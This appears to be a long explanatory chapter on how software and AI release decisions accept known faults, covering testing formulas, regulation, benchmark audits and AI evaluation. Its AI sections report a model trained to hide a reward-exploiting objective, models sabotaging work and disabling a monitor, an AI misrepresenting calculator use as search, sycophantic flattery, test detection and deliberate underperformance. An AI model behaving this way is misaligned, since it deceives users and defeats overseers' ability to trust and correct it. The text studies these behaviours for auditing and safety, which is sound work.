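The methods require an operational profile. People use a word processor in a fairly limited number of ways, but an operating system has to run countless programs on countless combinations of hardware, and each program may use it differently. Murphy and Levidow therefore thought constructing a profile for Windows was "difficult if not impossible". This seems somewhat overstated, because Microsoft was already collecting logs from customers' servers and could have used them to estimate how often common situations occur, though not rare ones.

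Their other, stronger objection is that reliability growth models need the kind of testing to stay fairly constant, whereas the Windows team kept changing its tests until release. New drivers and devices kept arriving, and customers configured early versions in ways nobody had foreseen. Suppose testers find 40 failures in 1000 tests, repair the bugs, add tests for new devices and then find 60 failures in the next 1000. Windows may have become more reliable while the tests became harder, but a growth model would show a decline.

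Microsoft aimed to make Windows 2000 more dependable at release than Windows NT 4.0. That target rose as the company kept improving NT 4.0 through service packs. Murphy and Levidow reported finding little or no useful research on release criteria for complex products.

### A formula for the release date

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto had proposed a formula for the release date two decades earlier, but it requires the steady testing that Microsoft didn't have. They published a growth model in 1979 and applied it to release dates in 1980.

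Let a be the expected number of bugs at the start, and b the rate at which testers find each remaining bug. After T weeks they will have found, on average,

a(1 − e^(−bT)),

which leaves ae^(−bT) bugs. Because testers have fewer bugs left to find, the number they find per week falls as well. It is abe^(−bT).

Now let c₁ be the cost of fixing a bug before release, c₂ the cost of the same bug after release, and c₃ the cost of a week's testing. If the company releases after T weeks and eventually pays for every bug, its expected cost is

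c₁a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c₂ae^(−bT) + c₃T.

Every bug that testers find before release saves c₂ − c₁. Another week of testing is therefore worthwhile as long as the number of bugs it will find, multiplied by this saving, exceeds c₃. The company should stop when

abe^(−bT) = c₃ / (c₂ − c₁).

Suppose a program starts with 1000 bugs and b is 0.05 per week, so that testers find about 50 in the first week. A fix costs $1000 before release (c₁) and $5000 afterwards (c₂), and a week of testing costs $20,000 (c₃). The company should stop testing when testers find 20,000 / (5000 − 1000) = 5 bugs a week, because fixing those five before release saves $20,000, the cost of the week's testing. That happens after about 46 weeks, when 100 bugs are left. If a bug costs $50,000 after release, the company should continue for about 96 weeks, until about 8 are left.

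Dividing the stopping rate by b gives the number of bugs left at release, c₃ / (b(c₂ − c₁)), which doesn't depend on how many bugs the program had to begin with. If it had started with 10,000, the company would test until week 92 and still release with 100 bugs. A company that starts with better code therefore releases sooner, but with the same number of bugs.

The model assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which Adams's data contradict, and that fixes never add bugs. It also needs a good estimate of b. If b is really 0.025, the right release date in the first example is week 64, with 200 bugs left.

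The formula's most important assumption is that every harm has a finite price. Suppose each remaining bug has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone, and the company values a life at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use in cost-benefit analysis. Each bug's expected cost then rises by $100,000, which raises c₂ from 5 to 105. With this value, the formula sets the release in week 111, when almost 4 bugs remain and there is about a 4 percent chance that one of them kills someone.

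Many people would reject that decision even if they accepted every step of the calculation. But if no finite price for a death is high enough, the discovery rate at which testing should stop, c₃ / (c₂ − c₁), becomes zero. The actual rate never reaches zero, so the company would test forever and nobody would benefit from the product. Okumoto and Goel also considered a required level of reliability alongside the costs. Such a requirement, like the one for aircraft, prevents a company from using the cost of testing to justify a dangerous product. Somebody still has to choose the level, and any level short of perfect reliability accepts some deaths.

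### Stricter rules for medical devices

American regulators allow medical devices to ship with known bugs, even though these devices can kill people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before they go on sale, asks the manufacturer for a list of the remaining bugs, which it calls "unresolved anomalies". Under the FDA's June 2023 guidance, the manufacturer should describe each bug, how it was found and, where possible, what caused it. The manufacturer should also evaluate the bug's effect on safety and effectiveness, and give a risk-based reason for not fixing it.

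Suppose a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein shows the wrong hour after the clocks change. The company might argue that the patient still gets the right dose because the pump measures doses with a separate timer. But the FDA's guidance also covers the people who operate the device. A nurse who uses the pump's clock to decide when to give another drug could make a dangerous mistake, and a programmer doing triage alone could easily overlook that risk.

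The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, is even more cautious about frequency. When manufacturers classify software by how dangerous it is, they have to assume that it will fail and consider only how much harm would follow, so Sink's second question is left out. This is reasonable because it is hard to prove that failures are rare, but it can require a lot of extra work on software that would hardly ever have failed.

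The FDA's list resembles the disclosure that Kaner wanted from software publishers, except that it goes to a regulator and patients don't normally see it. Unlike most patients, the regulator has the expertise to question the company's reasons, but it relies on the company to look for bugs and report them honestly. The guidance is also not legally binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way to satisfy the law.

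### The EU's bar on known exploitable vulnerabilities

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, from phone apps to video doorbells. It excludes some products that have their own rules, including medical devices and cars. It also excludes free software that isn't supplied commercially.

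An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker could effectively use under practical conditions. Most ordinary bugs don't qualify, so a company may still sell a photo program that it knows will crash on very large pictures. If an attacker could also use a malicious picture to take control of the computer, the company has to fix the bug or prevent attackers from using it before selling the program. It has to do this even if the fix would take three weeks and ordinary users hardly ever open such a picture.

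Like Kaner's proposal, a ban on known vulnerabilities may reward a company for not looking for them. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring a risk assessment, regular security tests and a list of the software components in each product. The list matters because many vulnerabilities are in components written by somebody else, like the OpenSSL library that contained Heartbleed. The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

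The Act's reporting rule has been in force since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a vulnerability in its product must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The rule also covers products put on sale before the Act's other requirements take effect. It makes it harder for a company to keep quiet about a bug that is already harming people, though it doesn't prevent a bad release.

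### Teams that fix every bug they find

In 1997, James Bach, who wrote the script that tested Kelly's time-clock program, defined software as "good enough" if it has sufficient benefits and no critical problems, its benefits sufficiently outweigh its problems, and improving it further would currently do more harm than good. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, but companies judge for themselves whether their products meet it.

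Some developers reject releasing software with known bugs and fix every bug as soon as they find it. Joel Spolsky, who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, wrote in 2000 that the schedule for an early version of Word for Windows allowed so little time that programmers wrote careless code and waited for bug reports before fixing it. According to one story, a programmer who was supposed to calculate the height of a line of text wrote a function that always returned 12. Microsoft later told its teams to fix existing bugs before writing new code.

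Fixing bugs promptly has advantages. A programmer can often repair yesterday's code in minutes, but after six months she has to work out again what it does, and other code may have come to depend on the mistake. In Goel and Okumoto's terms, c₁, the cost of fixing a bug during testing, rises the longer the bug stays open. A short list of open bugs also makes a new one easier to notice.

But a team with no known bugs may have plenty of unknown ones. It can also empty its tracker by closing reports without fixing the bugs, or by calling them "feature requests". The policy is easiest to follow in a new, small product. A team that inherits 21,000 postponed reports would have to stop other work for years, and some of its fixes would add new bugs. Spolsky himself wrote in 2001 that a bug is worth fixing only if the value of the fix exceeds its cost. The two positions are compatible, because a team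 can make a habit of fixing bugs early and still decide not to fix a rare, harmless one the day before release.

### Who pays for the bugs that remain

A more serious objection to "good enough" is that the company decides what is good enough while its customers bear much of the cost. In 2002 the research institute RTI estimated for NIST that inadequate software testing cost the American economy up to $59.5 billion a year, with users bearing more than half of that. The estimate is rough because RTI surveyed a few industries and scaled the results up to the whole economy.

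The release formula shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose each bug left in the program costs the company $5,000 and its users another $45,000. If the company counts only its own costs, it releases in week 46 with 100 bugs, whereas if it also counted its users' costs, it would wait until week 96 and release with 8. Releasing early saves the company about $635,000 and costs its users about $4.1 million.

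Customers who care about quality will buy from somebody else only if they know about the bugs. Debian's users can read a list of them before upgrading, but Microsoft's customers learned of the 63,000 potential defects from a leaked memo.

A better reply is that delay also harms users, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a new version would prevent a million crashes a year but has a new bug that will cause 200. If the company delays the release for a month to fix that bug, users will suffer about 83,000 crashes that the new version would have prevented. For an ordinary program, releasing now is clearly right, but if the 200 failures destroyed people's files, the delay might be worthwhile.

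Liability can make a company take some of its users' losses into account. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or as a download. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. If a defect causes injury, damages private property, or destroys data that isn't used professionally, the victim can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A licence can't exclude this liability. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

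The manufacturer is liable whether or not it knew about the bug, so it can't avoid liability by not looking. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but only in countries that keep this defence. This will probably be hard to prove for most bugs, because a missing test looks obvious in hindsight. Under the Directive, though, a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a spelling mistake in a menu doesn't make it defective.

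Some developers worry that strict liability will raise prices and discourage small companies, which can't spread the cost of one large claim over millions of customers. They may be right, though insurance could help, and the users who now lose their data can't spread the cost either. The Directive also doesn't cover many losses. If a storage app erases a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim compensation from the app's maker, but a shop that loses its orders to the same bug has to rely on other law or on its contract, which the maker probably wrote.

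## How well tests of AI models find faults

A company can apply a release rule only to bugs that somebody has found. Bugs are harder to find in an AI model than in the shop's order form, because most of what a software tester relies on either works differently or isn't available.

### From an order form to a chatbot

Suppose the online shop replaces its form with a chatbot that takes orders in ordinary language. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's vocabulary might contain 100,000 of them. That gives 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible messages of 1000 tokens, compared with 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible texts for the 20-character quantity field. Nobody could test every input in either case, so the larger number makes little practical difference.

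A bigger problem is that the tester no longer knows which inputs the program treats alike. On the form, she could assume that 400 and 500 would give the same result, because the code only compares the quantity with the limits. Angell and colleagues' experiment with reworded requests showed that she can't assume this for two wordings of a request.

If the chatbot is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as a web browser or the shop's database, its inputs also include whatever the tools return. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a single run of an agent can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of the files it works with and temporary network faults. A tester who repeats yesterday's request may therefore be running a different test, for example because the shop sold out of an item overnight.

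A model's answer can vary even when nothing else changes, because models usually pick each token partly at random. One successful rerun of a failed test is therefore not enough to close the report, as it was with the form. Suppose the chatbot quotes the wrong price in 1 of 100 answers to a certain question, and the developers retrain it. Even if the retraining changed nothing, the next answer has a 99 percent chance of being correct. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 300 correct answers in a row before she can be fairly confident that the error rate has fallen.

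A fault in a model is therefore often a mistake it makes some of the time, rather than an error in a particular line of code. The shop has to decide how often it will accept a wrong price, and retraining the chatbot to make fewer of these mistakes may make others more common, such as refusing reasonable orders.

The specification also has gaps. The shop can tell the chatbot to be helpful and not to give medical advice, but a customer may ask whether the cough syrup in her basket is safe with wine. The chatbot could refuse to answer, quote the label or tell her to ask a pharmacist, and sensible people might disagree about which of these is a failure. The shop can add a rule for this question after someone asks it, but it can't write rules in advance for every question customers might ask.

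There is no accepted measure of coverage for language models. Line coverage is useless because the computer runs much the same code for every answer. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a measure called neuron coverage for neural networks, which include language models. A neural network contains many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number for a given input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. They used it to guide an automatic search for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, and found thousands of errors.

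Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor target for testing. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that raising it produced tests that found fewer defects and looked less natural. One likely reason is that a neuron can contribute to many unrelated answers, so a test that activates it once does not check most of its effects.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues treat coverage as the two practical problems of collecting enough realistic conversations and detecting bad behaviour in them. This is sensible, but it doesn't show testers what percentage they have left out.

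### Errors in the tests themselves

Testers of the order form could tell from the specification whether 1000 was valid. Many tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored automatically. In 2026, several audits found that the scoring was often wrong.

SWE-bench measures whether models can repair real software. Each problem comes from an open-source project in which somebody reported a bug and a programmer fixed it. The model receives the report and the old code, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and selected 500 for an improved version called SWE-bench Verified.

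The checks on SWE-bench Verified missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the model had no way of knowing. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a working fix without that function failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the model had to fix all three to pass, although it was told about only one.

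OpenAI picked these 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share of faulty problems across all 500 would be 16.4 percent. But looking only at failures can't reveal tests that accept a bad fix, because the model appears to have solved those problems.

Flawed problems also distort scores more as models improve. Suppose 10 percent of a benchmark's problems are graded so that every correct answer is marked wrong. A model that solves half of the sound problems fails 55 percent of the whole benchmark, and the flawed problems cause less than a fifth of those failures. For a model that solves 95 percent of the sound problems, the failure rate drops to 14.5 percent, but the flawed problems cause more than two thirds of the failures.

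GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. The projects are public, so their fixes end up in training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a problem for at least some tasks, so a high score may partly measure memorization.

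OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed this closely, so they may contain further errors.

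The best score on these tasks was 80.3 percent, or about 587 of 731. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, that leaves 531 that were not, so the model with this score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tasks had such weak tests that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Outsiders had also noticed problems. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set that judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's higher figure, since a task with weak tests is broken but easy to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

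Mathematics tests can also contain faults, even though an answer is either right or wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42 percent. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Unlike OpenAI's audits, this one covered the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the corrected version, while the ranking of the models stayed similar.

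Errors like these are tolerable when a benchmark is used only to find out which model is best at mathematics, but they are more serious when a company uses one to check whether a model has become dangerous. A test that rejects correct answers makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

When no automatic test can judge an answer, companies often use a second model to grade it. The grading model's mistakes matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 answers are harmful, and the grading model catches all 10 but also flags 1 in 1000 of the harmless ones. It will flag about 110 answers, about 100 of them harmless. A company that relied on this count would think the fault was eleven times as common as it is.

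### Audits of models with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults a model has, so counting the ones that testers find doesn't show what share they miss. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills suggested estimating that share for ordinary programs by planting bugs in them. Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, along with 30 real ones. If the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones, the testers have found about three quarters of them too, and about 10 remain. But the person who plants the bugs can only guess whether they are as easy to find as the real ones.

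In 2025, Anthropic tried something similar with a language model in what it called an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Companies often train chatbots using scoring models that rate their answers. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the hidden objective was to exploit systematic biases in these scoring models, and Anthropic's researchers also trained the model to conceal this.

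Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective despite a lot of effort.

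Testers may well need access to a model's weights and training data, but four teams are too few to show it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. The three successes are better evidence for a more limited claim, that skilled people with good access can sometimes find an objective that somebody has tried to hide.

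Such teams are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that found the hidden objective of the same game in 13 percent of its attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as Wason's students kept proposing numbers that fitted their first guess. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43 percent of the time, so the agents probably made similar mistakes, or the pooling lost some correct findings.

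One hidden objective is also a very small sample of possible faults. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing tools. Results varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools for looking inside a model could help, but the automated auditor did best with tools that only questioned the model. This is a reason not to conclude too much from the fourth team's failure.

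Anthropic also tested a simpler version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that would sometimes sabotage Anthropic's work and two ordinary models for comparison. An AI auditing agent made up scenarios, tried them on the models and scored what happened. It produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

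With the agent's help, the human correctly classified all five models, three of which were saboteurs. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each ordinary model. The agent's own summaries and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but it didn't show up in the average scores. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour in 1990 conversations and 10 out of 10 in another ten. Its average is 2.04, which looks harmless, although in one of those ten conversations it may have disabled a safety monitor. The human succeeded because he read the conversations with the highest scores. A company that looks only at average scores can therefore release a model despite having evidence of its bad behaviour.

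Catching three out of three is encouraging but doesn't prove a high success rate. An audit that caught such models only 37 percent of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 attempts. The researchers also didn't train the models to hide their sabotage, so these faults were probably easier to find than the ones a company would worry about most. But the ordinary models in this experiment behaved worse than the models Anthropic sells, which made the sabotaging models harder to pick out.

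### Replaying real conversations

Planting faults shows whether testers can find them, but not how often users will encounter faults like them. For ordinary software, Cobb and Mills recommended drawing tests from real use, and OpenAI has developed a version of this for chatbots.

OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove the last answer from each and have the new model write a replacement. A third model grades the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations. If the grader flags too many answers, it will do so both times, which makes the forecast look accurate even if both rates are too high.

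The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a fault occurred in 10 out of 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The method also predicted changes in fault rates better than OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past. In 13 cases where both methods gave a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method got the direction right 12 times and the older tests 7 times.

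But Williams and colleagues also compared the method with a forecast that needs no new testing, which assumes that each fault will be exactly as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 faults and were no better on average. They did better where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the more accurate forecast in 8 of 11 such cases. Companies most want to know about those cases, though they can't identify them in advance.

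The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums but presented the calculation as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, especially in how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

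Imitated tools can probably be made more realistic. In a separate experiment with coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. At first, a model that compared imitated runs with real ones could usually tell them apart. After the imitating model received the original files and records of earlier tool responses, the judging model did little better than guess.

OpenAI says the replays would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is only one case, which the company worked out afterwards, because it found no other new kind of misbehaviour in the period. The method also can't measure faults that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day could therefore fail almost 500 times a day because of a fault too rare for the method to measure.

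The conversations don't cover all uses either. Williams and colleagues left out business customers and conversations with attached files, among others. People may also ask for new things once a more capable model is available. The researchers based their forecasts on old conversations, which caused less error than the simulated tools did, but a model that could suddenly do much more might attract very different requests.

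Another reason to test with real conversations is that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence that a model will behave well after release. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests, 5.1 percent of the replayed ones, and almost all of those from traditional evaluations.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. OpenAI found that using WildChat gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for a check that doesn't require the company to supply conversations.

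### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

Replays of ordinary conversations contain few deliberate attacks, so companies also need red teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes the largest public red-teaming contest up to that time. Over a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 leading models to break their rules. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people took part in March and April 2025, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

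That is about one success in 29 attempts, or roughly 30 per participant. Every system failed at least once. The results showed that the leading models of early 2025 could not reliably keep to their rules under attack.

The 3.4 percent success rate doesn't show how often these agents would break their rules in ordinary use, because the participants were looking for failures, and someone who finds an approach that works will use it again. Many of the 62,000 successes may also come from the same weakness, so they can't be counted as separate faults. If a few weaknesses caused most of the successes, companies might be able to fix them quickly, but if thousands did, retraining on the successful attacks would leave many for participants in the next contest to find.

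The contest also can't show what share of the weaknesses people found, because there was no list of planted faults to compare their findings with. An attacker who spent a year on one agent might find something that 2,000 people missed in a month.

### What a clean result can support

A successful attack or a solved task proves that a model can do something, but there is much more disagreement about what a failure proves. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, call a demonstrated ability a lower bound on what the model can do. Their best evidence that a failure doesn't set an upper bound is from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 percent of a certain class of security bugs on one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better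 tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Barnett and Thiergart think misuse is the easier problem. A company only has to know what attackers could get its model to do, not everything the model could do. Its own testers may also have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training. In principle, if these testers are better than any attacker and still find no way to misuse the model, the company has good evidence that attackers won't find one either. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that present evaluations meet this condition, especially when the attackers are governments. The condition also fails if somebody steals the model, because the thieves can then do whatever the testers could.

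They are more pessimistic about testing a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out, or deliberately do badly in a test. Evaluators also can't test for dangers they haven't thought of.

Many companies plan to rely on tests for a warning sign, an easier skill that should appear before a dangerous one. They hope the gap between the two skills, called a safety buffer, will give them time to act. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that one improvement may produce both skills at once.

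These are good reasons not to treat a clean evaluation as a guarantee, but companies still have to decide whether to release a model, and weaker evidence can help them. If testers get a model to do something seriously dangerous, they have a lower bound on what it can do, and that is enough to justify holding it back. The company doesn't need to know what else the model can do before it acts. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, and write that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken".

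A large safety margin can also make up for some uncertainty. Engineers don't know exactly what load would break a bridge, so they build it to carry much more than the load they expect. Similarly, if a model fails at much easier versions of a dangerous task after skilled people have tried hard to make it succeed, it is less likely to manage the real task with slightly better tools. But the margin has to be very large, because better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by a factor of 14, and benchmark errors can also hide some capability. The argument is much weaker for the tested model's successor, to which Barnett and Thiergart's objection about warning signs fully applies.

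Testers could also look for evidence inside the model. Barnett and Thiergart say that the limits they describe apply to evaluations based on observed behaviour, so a reliable way of reading a model's goals from its weights would avoid some of them, but nobody has one yet. The auditing game suggests that access to weights and training data can help, while AuditBench suggests that tools for inspecting a model's internals still add less than asking the model good questions. For now, such evidence can raise or lower a company's confidence somewhat, but it can't replace the other tests.

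By early 2025, it was getting harder to argue that a model is safe because it can't do anything very dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how quickly models were reaching top scores on the tests used to support that argument. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained that once the argument no longer held, companies would have to argue that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely. To support that claim, testers have to attack the safeguards, for example by acting as a model that is trying to get past its monitors. A successful attack shows that the safeguards don't work. If every attack fails, the company's confidence in the safeguards should depend on how good the testers were and how long they tried.

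## AI release decisions and the faults they accept

Someone has to decide whether to release a model, however incomplete the tests are. OpenAI has published fairly detailed accounts of several of these decisions. Much of this is ordinary triage, but AI companies sometimes also delay a model because it is too capable in some area.

### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

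OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. When OpenAI trains a model on scores for its answers, it combines several, such as scores for correctness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The April update made several changes, including adding a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

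OpenAI also tested the combined model. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while and the Model Spec discourages it.

Experienced employees also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers.

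This decision was more reasonable than it now looks, since testers probably have vague doubts about many models that turn out fine. But the user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had partly trained the updated model to earn them. If people reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. CrowdStrike had a similar problem when its checking program relied on the same wrong number as the rules it checked. The employees' impressions didn't depend on clicks, which was a good reason to give them more weight.

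The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

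OpenAI then changed its release criteria. Deception, unreliability, false statements and problems with a model's personality can now block a launch, even if OpenAI can't measure them precisely and the user trial went well. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish known limitations even with small updates. In Debian's terms, it added new kinds of release-critical bug. This is an improvement, but somebody must still be willing to argue, shortly before a launch, that the good numbers are misleading.

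### Thresholds for what a model can do

OpenAI wanted to remove flattery, but it may want to keep the skills that its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers. The policy has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI text archived by ConductAtlas, a model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

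OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Under Microsoft's bug bar, a team fixes a serious bug before releasing the product. When an AI model crosses a capability threshold, the company usually keeps the skill, which defenders can also use, and adds safeguards until it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The number of faults doesn't affect the rating, so a model with no known bugs can be rated Critical, higher than a chatbot that constantly makes things up. The closest older rule is the medical standard IEC 62304, which also classifies software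 only by how much harm it could do.

OpenAI also applies safeguards before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold, which is sensible because testers can rarely prove that a model lacks a skill. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

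On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had in fact crossed the threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a benchmark that tests the ability to attack known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

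Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, under the policy it had at the time, by introducing stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. In November 2026, it announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because this rule doesn't depend on any test result, a model can't avoid it by deliberately doing badly in a test, though two weeks may be too short to discover much.

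Thresholds leave a lot to the company's judgment. OpenAI decides which systems count as well protected and whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even though it also wants to sell the model. The thresholds will also become less useful for telling models apart as more models exceed them. For example, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. If every new model is above the threshold, the release decision depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work.

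### The faults listed for GPT-6 Astra

When companies release an important model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly describes improvements, but we can also read it as a list of known faults that the company decided to ship.

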